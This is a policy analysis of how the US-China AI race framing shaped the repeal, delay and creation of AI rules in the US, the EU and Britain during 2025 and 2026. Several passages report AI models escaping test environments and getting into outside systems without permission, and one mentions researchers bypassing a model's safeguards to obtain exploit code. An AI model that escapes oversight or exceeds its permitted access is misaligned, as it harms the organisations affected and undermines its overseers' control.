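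The models also treat each competitor as a single actor, and the United States isn't one. With several teams in *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the team in second place, which may well be another American company. Suppose an American rival is 0.02 behind with enmity of 0.2, and a Chinese rival is 0.2 behind with enmity of 1. The American rival limits the leader's safety to 0.02/0.2 = 0.1, and the Chinese one limits it to 0.2/1 = 0.2. A longer lead over China wouldn't make the leader safer, because the American rival sets the lower limit. A common rule for American companies would remove that limit and let safety rise to 0.2. A longer lead over China, or less enmity with it, would raise the leader's safety only after that.

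## Rules repealed, blocked or postponed in the name of competition

In several of the race models, a single rule that binds every American developer improves safety more than a longer lead over China does. The United States had a weak federal rule of this kind until Trump repealed it in January 2025, and Congress had not passed another by early December 2026. Over those two years, politicians in Washington and Europe usually gave competition as their reason for removing or delaying AI rules. They meant different things by competition, and several of the measures do not mention China.

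### Biden's order and what replaced it

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, mainly required frontier developers to disclose information. A company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its own safety tests. The order had no approval step or waiting period. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that would have required these disclosures quarterly, but never finalized it.

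Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and signed his own three days later. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) calls for American leadership in AI and for AI free from "ideological bias", and it names no rival country. Its policy is to "sustain and enhance" America's global dominance in AI (reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*). Officials had to immediately review what agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend or revise anything that conflicted with the new policy. They also had 180 days to write an action plan for dominance, but the order set no date for new safety rules.

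Repealing Biden's order saved developers some paperwork but hardly any time, because the order had never made them wait. The government lost early notice of new models, since a report made during training can reach officials months before release. The voluntary testing programme of 2026 covers only the models that companies choose to submit.

The action plan, *Winning the Race*, came out on 23 July 2025. It names China, for instance in a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The plan called for federal agencies to steer AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws without interfering with "prudent" ones, but it didn't explain how to tell the two apart. It also called for the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, to review the investigations it had opened under Biden in case these held back AI innovation. Parts of the plan added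 security measures and testing, so it wasn't purely deregulatory.

### The ten-year ban

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have barred states from enforcing their laws on AI models and systems for ten years. Laws that applied to everyone, such as those against fraud, would have survived. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the ban would have replaced the other state laws with "essentially nothing".

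The ban's length doesn't fit the argument for it, because the ban would have run until 2035, long after the period when speed was supposed to matter most. Most people who think the race will be decisive expect it to be decided within a few years, and the best-known Chinese target date is 2030.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, because a budget bill can only contain measures that affect the budget. He then agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws protecting children and artists. Blackburn later withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Cruz had listed China among the ban's opponents, along with Gavin Newsom and a teachers' union leader, but he voted with the majority.

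The vote is weaker evidence against the race framing than it seems from the tally. Blackburn was worried about children and about musicians whose voices AI can copy. Seventeen Republican governors had asked Congress to drop the ban, mainly to keep their states' powers. Hardly anyone in the debate tried to show whether state laws would make the United States lose its lead. These other concerns outweighed the China argument, but most senators never rejected it.

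Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). This time they hoped to put the ban into the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but the negotiators left it out.

### California and New York legislate anyway

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Some opponents argued that the bill would weaken the United States against China. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September, but his stated objection was that it covered models based on their size, even if they weren't used for anything risky, and ignored smaller models that might be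 just as dangerous.

Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024 but signed the much lighter SB 53 a year later, three months after the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, about a week after Trump ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the Washington Examiner, quotes Hochul as saying that New York is "setting the rules of the road instead of letting AI run the show". Illinois followed in the summer of 2026 with a law that also requires independent audits.

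SB 53 and the RAISE Act passed partly because they are so light. Neither delays a release, so it was hard to argue that they would make the US lose the AI race to China. Earlier versions that could have stopped a release failed when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and Hochul changed the first RAISE bill. Fear of losing to China may have contributed to both failures, but so did lobbying and the wish to keep a rich industry in the state, and the public record doesn't show how much each mattered.

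SB 53's requirements are light enough that, as Bullock points out, a company can comply by publishing a document that covers every required heading but reveals very little. His example is xAI, whose published safety plan describes its practices only in cursory, general terms, even though Elon Musk often warns that superintelligence could end humanity.

### An order against state laws

Trump signed his order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. It describes them as "cumbersome", "onerous" and "excessive", as the National Law Review notes, and promises a "minimally burdensome national standard" in their place. The order refers to a race with adversaries for supremacy, and at the signing Trump said that either the United States or China would win. He complained that Chinese companies need approval from one source while American companies might need it from fifty.

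Chinese companies mostly deal with one national regulator, but they must satisfy it before they open a chatbot to the public, which no American state requires. The comparison supports having a single rule-maker, but it doesn't show that the rules should be light.

A president can't cancel a state law by order, so Trump gave the Justice Department 30 days to set up a group that would challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the laws it considered onerous, and states with listed laws could lose some broadband funding. Other officials were to draft a proposal for Congress. The state laws stayed in force in the meantime, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned.

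The White House published its proposed legislative framework in March 2026. It asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" but to leave alone general laws on fraud and child protection, local control over where data centres go, and the states' own use of AI. Under the framework, states should not regulate AI development at all because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with foreign policy and national security consequences, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

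That is a decent argument for federal regulation, since a model that can break into computers anywhere is not a matter for California alone. But the framework would have taken the subject away from the states, on the grounds that it was too important for them, and left most of it to the companies. The White House also told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to the IAPP's *A view from DC*, and to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards. No existing agency was responsible for testing whether a frontier model could cause a catastrophe and for acting on the result. CAISI could test models, but only with the companies' consent.

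Some Republicans wanted more than this. According to the National Law Review, a bill called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would also override state laws on catastrophic risk, but would put a legal duty of care on developers. The Review says the bill contains far more regulation than its deregulatory purpose suggests.

### The Great American AI Act

The most serious federal attempt was the Great American AI Act, which two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released in draft on 4 June 2026. Obernolte had supported the ten-year ban and had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept pre-emption. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had persuaded her to support the bill. The draft gave her federal safety duties in exchange for a three-year override of state laws.

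The joint article *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) put little emphasis on China. It argued that "other nations" were shaping AI standards around their own interests and that the United States should not leave the standards to them. It objected mainly that Americans' protection from AI risks depended on where they lived.

The override soon became the draft's main problem. It covered any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, and people disagreed about which laws that included. DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), thought it could cover the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, while the Washington Examiner reported that the draft would leave those laws alone. Trahan's own office expected the override to reach beyond frontier safety. Its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework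 FAQ* (2026) listed a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated images. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless the override was narrowed.

They did so in July, when they introduced the safety part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations as Biden's order and puts more duties on larger companies:

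- Every developer of a model above the threshold would have to publish a report on its abilities and risks by the time of release, and report serious safety incidents.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and pay for an independent audit every year.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a verifier, licensed by the government, who could see its unredacted records at any time.

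A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Breaking the rules could cost a company up to $1 million per violation per day.

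Unlike the earlier American measures, the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's release, its use inside the company, or its further development. A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then issue the suspension. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, no federal official could restrict a model on these grounds in any other way. That would rule out improvised bans like the one on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

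A 90-day stop would delay one company by about three months but the country by much less, because the other American developers could keep working. If the second-best American company were only a few weeks behind the one that stopped, the American lead over China would shrink by those few weeks.

Under the safety standard in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The definition of that standard doesn't restrict which benefits count. A company could therefore argue that staying ahead of China is an enormous benefit that justifies a release the other benefits would not. A verifier might reject this argument, but nothing in the definition would support the rejection.

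In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), ARI, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, objects that the bill would override state laws immediately and permanently, while the market for verifiers would take years to set up. Commerce would have 180 days to write its rules, and large developers would have a year before their plans and first audits were due. If Congress had passed the bill on 1 December 2026, on ARI's reading the state duties would have lapsed that day, and no law would have required a safety plan until 1 December 2027. Most companies would probably have kept publishing their plans, and the emergency power would presumably have covered the worst cases. The gap is still odd in a safety law, and Congress could easily close it by delaying the override until the federal duties begin.

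Several sponsors of the FRONTIER Act cited competition as a reason for having rules when they introduced the bill. In remarks printed in the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, described an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. She then said that innovation and guardrails are both "necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries".

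Only three states have frontier safety laws, and Bullock finds their transparency rules substantially identical, so the usual argument for pre-emption, that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies down, is mostly hypothetical for frontier safety. A better argument is that the federal government has more capacity to oversee auditors. In Illinois, companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the law asks only for accepted auditing standards and demonstrated competence, so auditors have a reason to be lenient. The Commerce Department could write detailed standards, license auditors and revoke their licences.

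Knapp (2026), in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, argues that the fight over state powers keeps Congress from passing safety rules that have much broader support. Knapp works for an advocacy group that wants such rules, but his account fits what happened. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the autumn recess until Congress passed AI safeguards.

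The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before January, when a new Congress controlled by Democrats takes office. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that Trahan will again push for independent experts to test leading models against safety standards. Trump could veto any such bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Democrats could instead attach the rules to a bill that has to pass, as Republicans tried to do with pre-emption in 2025.

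### The refusal to slow down and the Accord

When Trump refused to slow the industry in September 2026, he was rejecting new federal rules, since there were none to repeal. Besides pointing to China, he called the companies' fears "a hoax" and wrote that the country needed only a "strong and smart (high IQ) president" to keep it safe. Garekar reports that David Sacks suspected the companies of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals. That argument is about competition between companies, not with China. It is a fair worry about rules in general, since large firms can more easily afford lawyers and auditors, but it applies less to the FRONTIER Act, whose heaviest duties fall only on companies that spend billions.

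Two weeks later Trump offered a substitute for regulation. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The text takes up a single page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of checks that it asks of companies with frontier models:

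1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
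4. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The wording about getting into computer systems is a response to real incidents. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test and then got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had reported similar incidents.

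The layers are sensible, and the third resembles the audits in the FRONTIER Act. But the Accord creates no legal duty, so a company that ignored it would not be fined. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The accounts of the text mention no date by which the companies must have the checks in place, and no test result that would require them to hold a model back. The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

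The people in the room disagreed about the voluntary safety pact they had signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also said he might set up a ten-person board to police AI safety, but the article does not say who would be on it.

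The Accord could make a later law easier to pass, because six companies have publicly agreed that outside audits are reasonable. It could also make one harder to pass, by letting the White House say it has dealt with the problem. Trump's remark that day about "tremendous self-policing" suggests the White House may use the Accord this way.

### Europe postpones

US Vice President JD Vance told leaders at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He criticised the European Union's privacy and online-content laws and warned against cheap technology from authoritarian states, a fairly clear reference to China. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed.

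That same week the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, announced that it would withdraw a planned AI liability law, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win damages. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement on the law. It had been preparing the list of withdrawals since before Vance spoke, so his speech can't have been the main cause, although the timing made the withdrawal look like a concession to Washington.

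Europeans had their own version of the argument. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He noted that about 70% of the world's foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products, had come from the United States since 2017. He feared Europe was falling behind both the United States and China. He blamed complicated and overlapping rules, a shortage of investment, high energy prices and a divided market. A year later he called for a pause in the next stage of the AI Act until its drawbacks were clearer.

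That stage concerns high-risk AI, which the Act defines mostly by its use. Systems that rank job applicants, decide who gets a loan or help the police fall into this group. So does AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Companies that sell these systems must manage the risks the systems pose, keep records, allow human oversight and meet requirements for accuracy and security.

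In July 2025, after dozens of European companies had asked for a two-year delay to the EU's AI Act, a European Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. In November, however, the Commission proposed a delay as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. The European Parliament and the member states agreed on the final dates in May 2026, three months before the main deadline.

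| Duty under the AI Act | Old date | Final date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |

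The delay came partly from fear of falling behind and partly because the technical standards weren't ready. For example, the Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leaves European standards bodies to decide what that means and how to measure it. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the law. The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, and the standards bodies missed that date by a wide margin. Many governments were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules, and the Commission missed its own deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk.

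These problems would have existed even if China and the United States had no AI industry. Without standards, companies would have had to guess what the law required in August 2026, and regulators in 27 countries might have guessed differently. The Commission's proposal fits this explanation well, because it would have started the high-risk rules six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than the dates now in the law.

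Parliament and the member states dropped that link and kept the latest dates. This gave companies certainty, but most of the high-risk rules will now wait until December 2027 even if the standards are ready a year earlier. The missing standards also don't explain other parts of the Commission's proposal, such as lighter paperwork for mid-sized companies and looser limits on the use of personal data to train AI. The Commission justified the whole package largely by competitiveness. The missing standards would probably have forced some delay on their own, but worry about competition made the delay easier to agree on and may have made it longer.

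The omnibus delayed the AI Act's rules on hiring software and medical devices but kept the original timetable for general-purpose models, the part of the Act that matters most for the race with China. The duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine their developers began a year later. Developers of the most capable models, whose development American officials say must not slow down, must test them for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

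### Britain waits for Washington

Three days after Vance's speech, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on crime and national security. The institute stopped working on bias and freedom of speech. The US government renamed its own institute four months later. The British change made little difference to work on the most serious dangers, as the institute went on testing frontier models, including Kimi K3, for hacking and other dangerous abilities.

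The delay to Britain's AI bill has mattered more. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ministers first expected to publish a bill within months. In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported that they had put it off, partly to align with the Trump administration and partly because they feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. Britain has no frontier developer of its own that could beat China's, but the race between America and China affected its policy because the government was competing for American investment and goodwill. Parliament had still passed no such law by December 2026, so testing by the AI Security Institute remains voluntary for AI companies.

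## Rules added in the name of competition

The wish to beat China has also produced new rules. Most restrict what foreigners can buy, copy or use, and few limit how American companies develop their own models.

### Chips for China

The oldest and strictest of these rules are the export controls on chips. Since 2022 the Commerce Department has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Companies needed a licence to sell China any chip above certain performance limits, and officials would refuse it by default, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) explains. The aim is to leave Chinese developers with less computing power for training and running models.

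Under Trump, the controls have changed direction several times:

| When | What the administration did | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to fit the earlier limits | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Announced the end of Biden's "AI diffusion" rule, a broader set of controls on chips and model weights | Looser |
| July 2025 | Let H20 sales resume | Looser |
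| December 2025 and January 2026 | Opened the way for sales of the much stronger H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Tightened controls on overseas access to advanced computing | Tighter |

Officials cited competition as the reason for loosening export controls as well as for tightening them. Commerce said the diffusion rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Trump allowed H200 sales "to strengthen national security", in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

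Officials now judge each H200 export application separately, and the government takes 25% of the revenue. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that the Constitution forbids export taxes and that a statute forbids fees for export licences. The government therefore collects its share through a 25% import tariff on chips made abroad, which must pass through the United States for laboratory testing, as the law firm Covington (2026) explains. The tariff raises money but doesn't change what a Chinese lab can do with the chips.

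Many members of Congress disliked the change. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for two years and let Congress veto later licences, according to Introl's *The H200 Paradox*.

### Arming a rival or keeping a customer

Supporters of the controls argue that chip sales arm a rival. Anthropic says that Chinese labs have the talent to compete but not the computing power. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic adds that with tighter controls, American developers could have about 11 times as much computing power as China's whole AI sector.

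Supporters of sales want to keep the world using American technology. Developers who build their software around Nvidia's chips tend to keep buying them, and each sale deprives Huawei of money it could spend on catching up. Sacks and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, both campaigned for H200 sales, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*.

The case for selling American chips to China assumes that China will become dependent on them, and there are signs it won't. In December 2025, days after Trump announced the H200 decision, Sacks himself said China was rejecting the chip (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the likely effect of American chips "huge, really huge" but didn't expect them to slow China's drive for self-sufficiency.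 If he is right, sales would give China computing power without making it dependent.

A better argument for sales is that the controls push China to build its own chips faster. Chinese experts predicted this in the Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026). Anthropic suspects that such statements are meant to influence Washington, and notes that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls. Nvidia and Anthropic each stand to gain from the policy they favour. But if the aim is to preserve the American lead over the next few years, the evidence supports restriction.

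### Smuggling

Chinese companies can get round the controls by buying chips through intermediaries in Southeast Asia, or by renting time on chips in data centres there. The November rule requires licences for some overseas access, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Two days after the rule took effect, PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

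The Senate Banking Committee was not satisfied, and at its hearing on 3 December 2026 senators questioned Huang about smuggling and about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore. Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*), but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

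Export controls can win votes from people who disagree about almost every other AI rule. At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing with Nvidia chief Jensen Huang, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that "losing this race is not an option" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Huang also said that America must win (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, wants to rein in AI development at home, but she said she had never met an American who would let the Chinese military use American AI.

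### What Mythos changed

According to Bullock, the administration spent the months before April 2026 dismissing worries about AI and national security and concentrating on overriding state laws. Then Anthropic announced its bug-finding model, Mythos Preview. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Attackers could use the same ability to break into systems. Hoodline (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, called in the heads of major banks to warn them.

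The White House then stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, but officials couldn't agree on a general policy. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested that new models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug", meaning approval before sale. The White House chief of staff and Sacks quickly played this down, and Hassett backed off, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). Commerce and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the testing. CAISI, part of Commerce, published a page about new testing agreements with AI companies, but its staff had to take it down within days and got no explanation.

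Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing in mid-May added to the delay. One industry source told Axios that the administration might wait for the summit's outcome before deciding anything. During the trip, Bessent said the two countries would set up an AI safety protocol, and that this was possible only because the United States was ahead, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

Sacks argued that what American labs did was not the real issue, because Chinese models would have advanced hacking skills within about six months. He had a point, since testing an American model doesn't stop a Chinese one. But American testers can use those six months to find weaknesses with the stronger American model and get them fixed, so his warning is a reason to test quickly rather than skip testing.

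By 21 May the administration had drafted an order that would let companies voluntarily give security agencies up to 90 days of access to a model before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg then lobbied Trump against it, and he called off the signing, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would become a licensing system in practice, and that a later president could make it compulsory.

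The order that Trump signed on 2 June told officials to design a voluntary scheme within 60 days. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out these steps:

1. Officials create a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
2. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
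3. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that companies running things like power grids can strengthen their defences first.

The order rules out using the scheme to create compulsory licensing. The cut from 90 days to 30 may also be smaller than it looks. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, the draft's 90 days ran up to public release. The final order's 30 days end when trusted partners get the model. If those partners have it for another month or two before general release, the government could still learn a lot by then.

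CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported in August that the scheme was complete. The White House still hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore couldn't check how demanding it was.

### An export ban on an American model

Researchers at Amazon got round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary scheme, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 or its sister model Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

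Lutnick based his legal case partly on the risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use that risk to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. Commerce had also long advised companies that using software over the internet wasn't an export.

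An American criminal could have exploited the gap in Fable's safeguards as easily as a Chinese spy, but the order restricted only foreigners. The order kept the model from American criminals only because Anthropic had to shut out everyone. Export law let the government act quickly, but it was poorly suited to a safety problem that had little to do with nationality.

Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added a safeguard that blocked the reported behaviour. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. They also quote Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, who said it was unclear how the administration would treat Chinese models in the American market that were equally dangerous but had weaker safeguards.

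### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

When Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI in June 2025, he also changed its job. It was to be the industry's main contact for voluntary testing and to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign AI systems, including any hidden weaknesses or foreign influence in them, which it has done in its reports on DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

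These reports are useful as safety research. DeepSeek's failure to refuse malicious requests matters to anyone who uses the model, and the hacking tests help defenders judge how much time they have. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the institute's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency. The public may therefore learn more from CAISI about the faults of Chinese models than about those of the American models most Americans use.

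Trump's June order gave security agencies the leading role in testing and didn't mention CAISI. The NSA has hacking expertise and classified information that CAISI may lack. But CAISI's broader remit would make it a more natural choice to test for biological risks, which the order's hacking test doesn't cover.

### Can safety standards help a country win?

Autumn Dorsey of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, uses competition with China to argue for AI regulation in *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* (Dorsey, 2025). She says the winner will be the country whose people use AI, not just the one that develops it first. China can order people to use it, but the United States has to persuade them. She cites surveys in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI products did more good than harm. She also cites a finding that 81% of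 respondents would trust AI more if laws governed its use. She therefore wants Congress to pass federal standards before it overrides state laws.

One gap in her argument is that the power to compel people to use AI doesn't explain why so many Chinese people say they like it. Another is that people who say in a survey that laws would increase their trust might not act differently if those laws passed, and many already use products they distrust. Still, trust probably matters a good deal where mistakes can do serious harm, as in hospitals and banks. It matters less to the military argument for racing, which depends on who has the most capable model, not on how many people use AI at work.

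Preventing theft is a stronger competitive reason for standards, because requiring companies to guard their model weights directly protects the lead. Tighter security can slow researchers down, but it needn't delay a release. The June order makes it national policy to protect American technology from theft by adversaries, and three days later the president signed a memorandum directing security agencies to help companies secure their data centres.

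Even useful standards take time, which is the usual objection to them. Industry representatives raised it against the 90-day window, and they were right that the window could slow releases. But companies also lose time when there is no settled process. Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks after it was shut down without warning, when customers had already started to rely on it. One industry source had told Axios in May that companies didn't want to recreate the process "on the fly" for each new model.

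### Which risks get attention

The race framing makes it easier to pass rules against dangers that involve a foreign enemy. Spies might steal a model, hackers working for a rival state might use one to attack a power grid, and Americans might adopt Chinese models with weak safeguards or hidden flaws. Export controls, the NSA's hacking test and CAISI's reports all address such threats.

Loss of control gets less attention. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. A model that is poor at hacking but deceives its operators could fall outside the June order. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. He was also among those pushing for tighter restrictions on Mythos, according to TechCentral.ie (2026), citing Politico.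 The two positions are consistent if the main worry is that an enemy could obtain a dangerous tool.

The omission is partial. The presidential memorandum requires AI systems used for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and the September Accord calls for companies to check that their models behave as intended. But the memorandum covers only the government's own use, and the Accord is voluntary.

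Domestic harms fit even less well into an argument about China. Dorsey describes chatbots that encourage self-harm or produce sexual content for minors, and she links them to the race by arguing that people won't adopt technology they distrust. But if a harmful chatbot turned out to be popular, the competitive reason for restricting it would disappear, even though it would still harm children.

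## Whether the framing drives policy or only justifies it

Politicians have cited China both when loosening AI rules and when tightening them, so it is unclear how much the race framing influences policy. It could change what officials decide, give them a respectable reason for what they already wanted, or have little effect because votes depend on other things. Fear of China has clearly changed policy on chips. On safety rules, it looks more like a justification, though it may have affected a few close decisions.

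Different evidence would support each possibility:

- If the framing changes decisions, officials should stress China in private as well as in public, and accept costs to their own side to stay ahead.
- If it is a justification, people who talk about China should ask for much the same things as people who don't, and ignore the argument when it points the other way.
- If it has little effect, a bill should do no better when its supporters say it will help to beat China.

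### One race, many requests

At the Senate Commerce Committee's May 2025 hearing on "Winning the AI Race", Ted Cruz, the chairman, said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and that light rules were the way to do it (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, also wanted to win, and concluded that the government should back technical standards. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wanted more electricians and faster federal wetlands permits, which he said took 18 to 24 months. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio complained that too much new electricity came from wind and solar when his region had plenty of natural gas.

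The speakers mostly asked for what their company or party would have wanted without a race, though a country might need most of those things to win one. They contradicted each other on standards. Cruz called "standards" a frequent code word for regulation.

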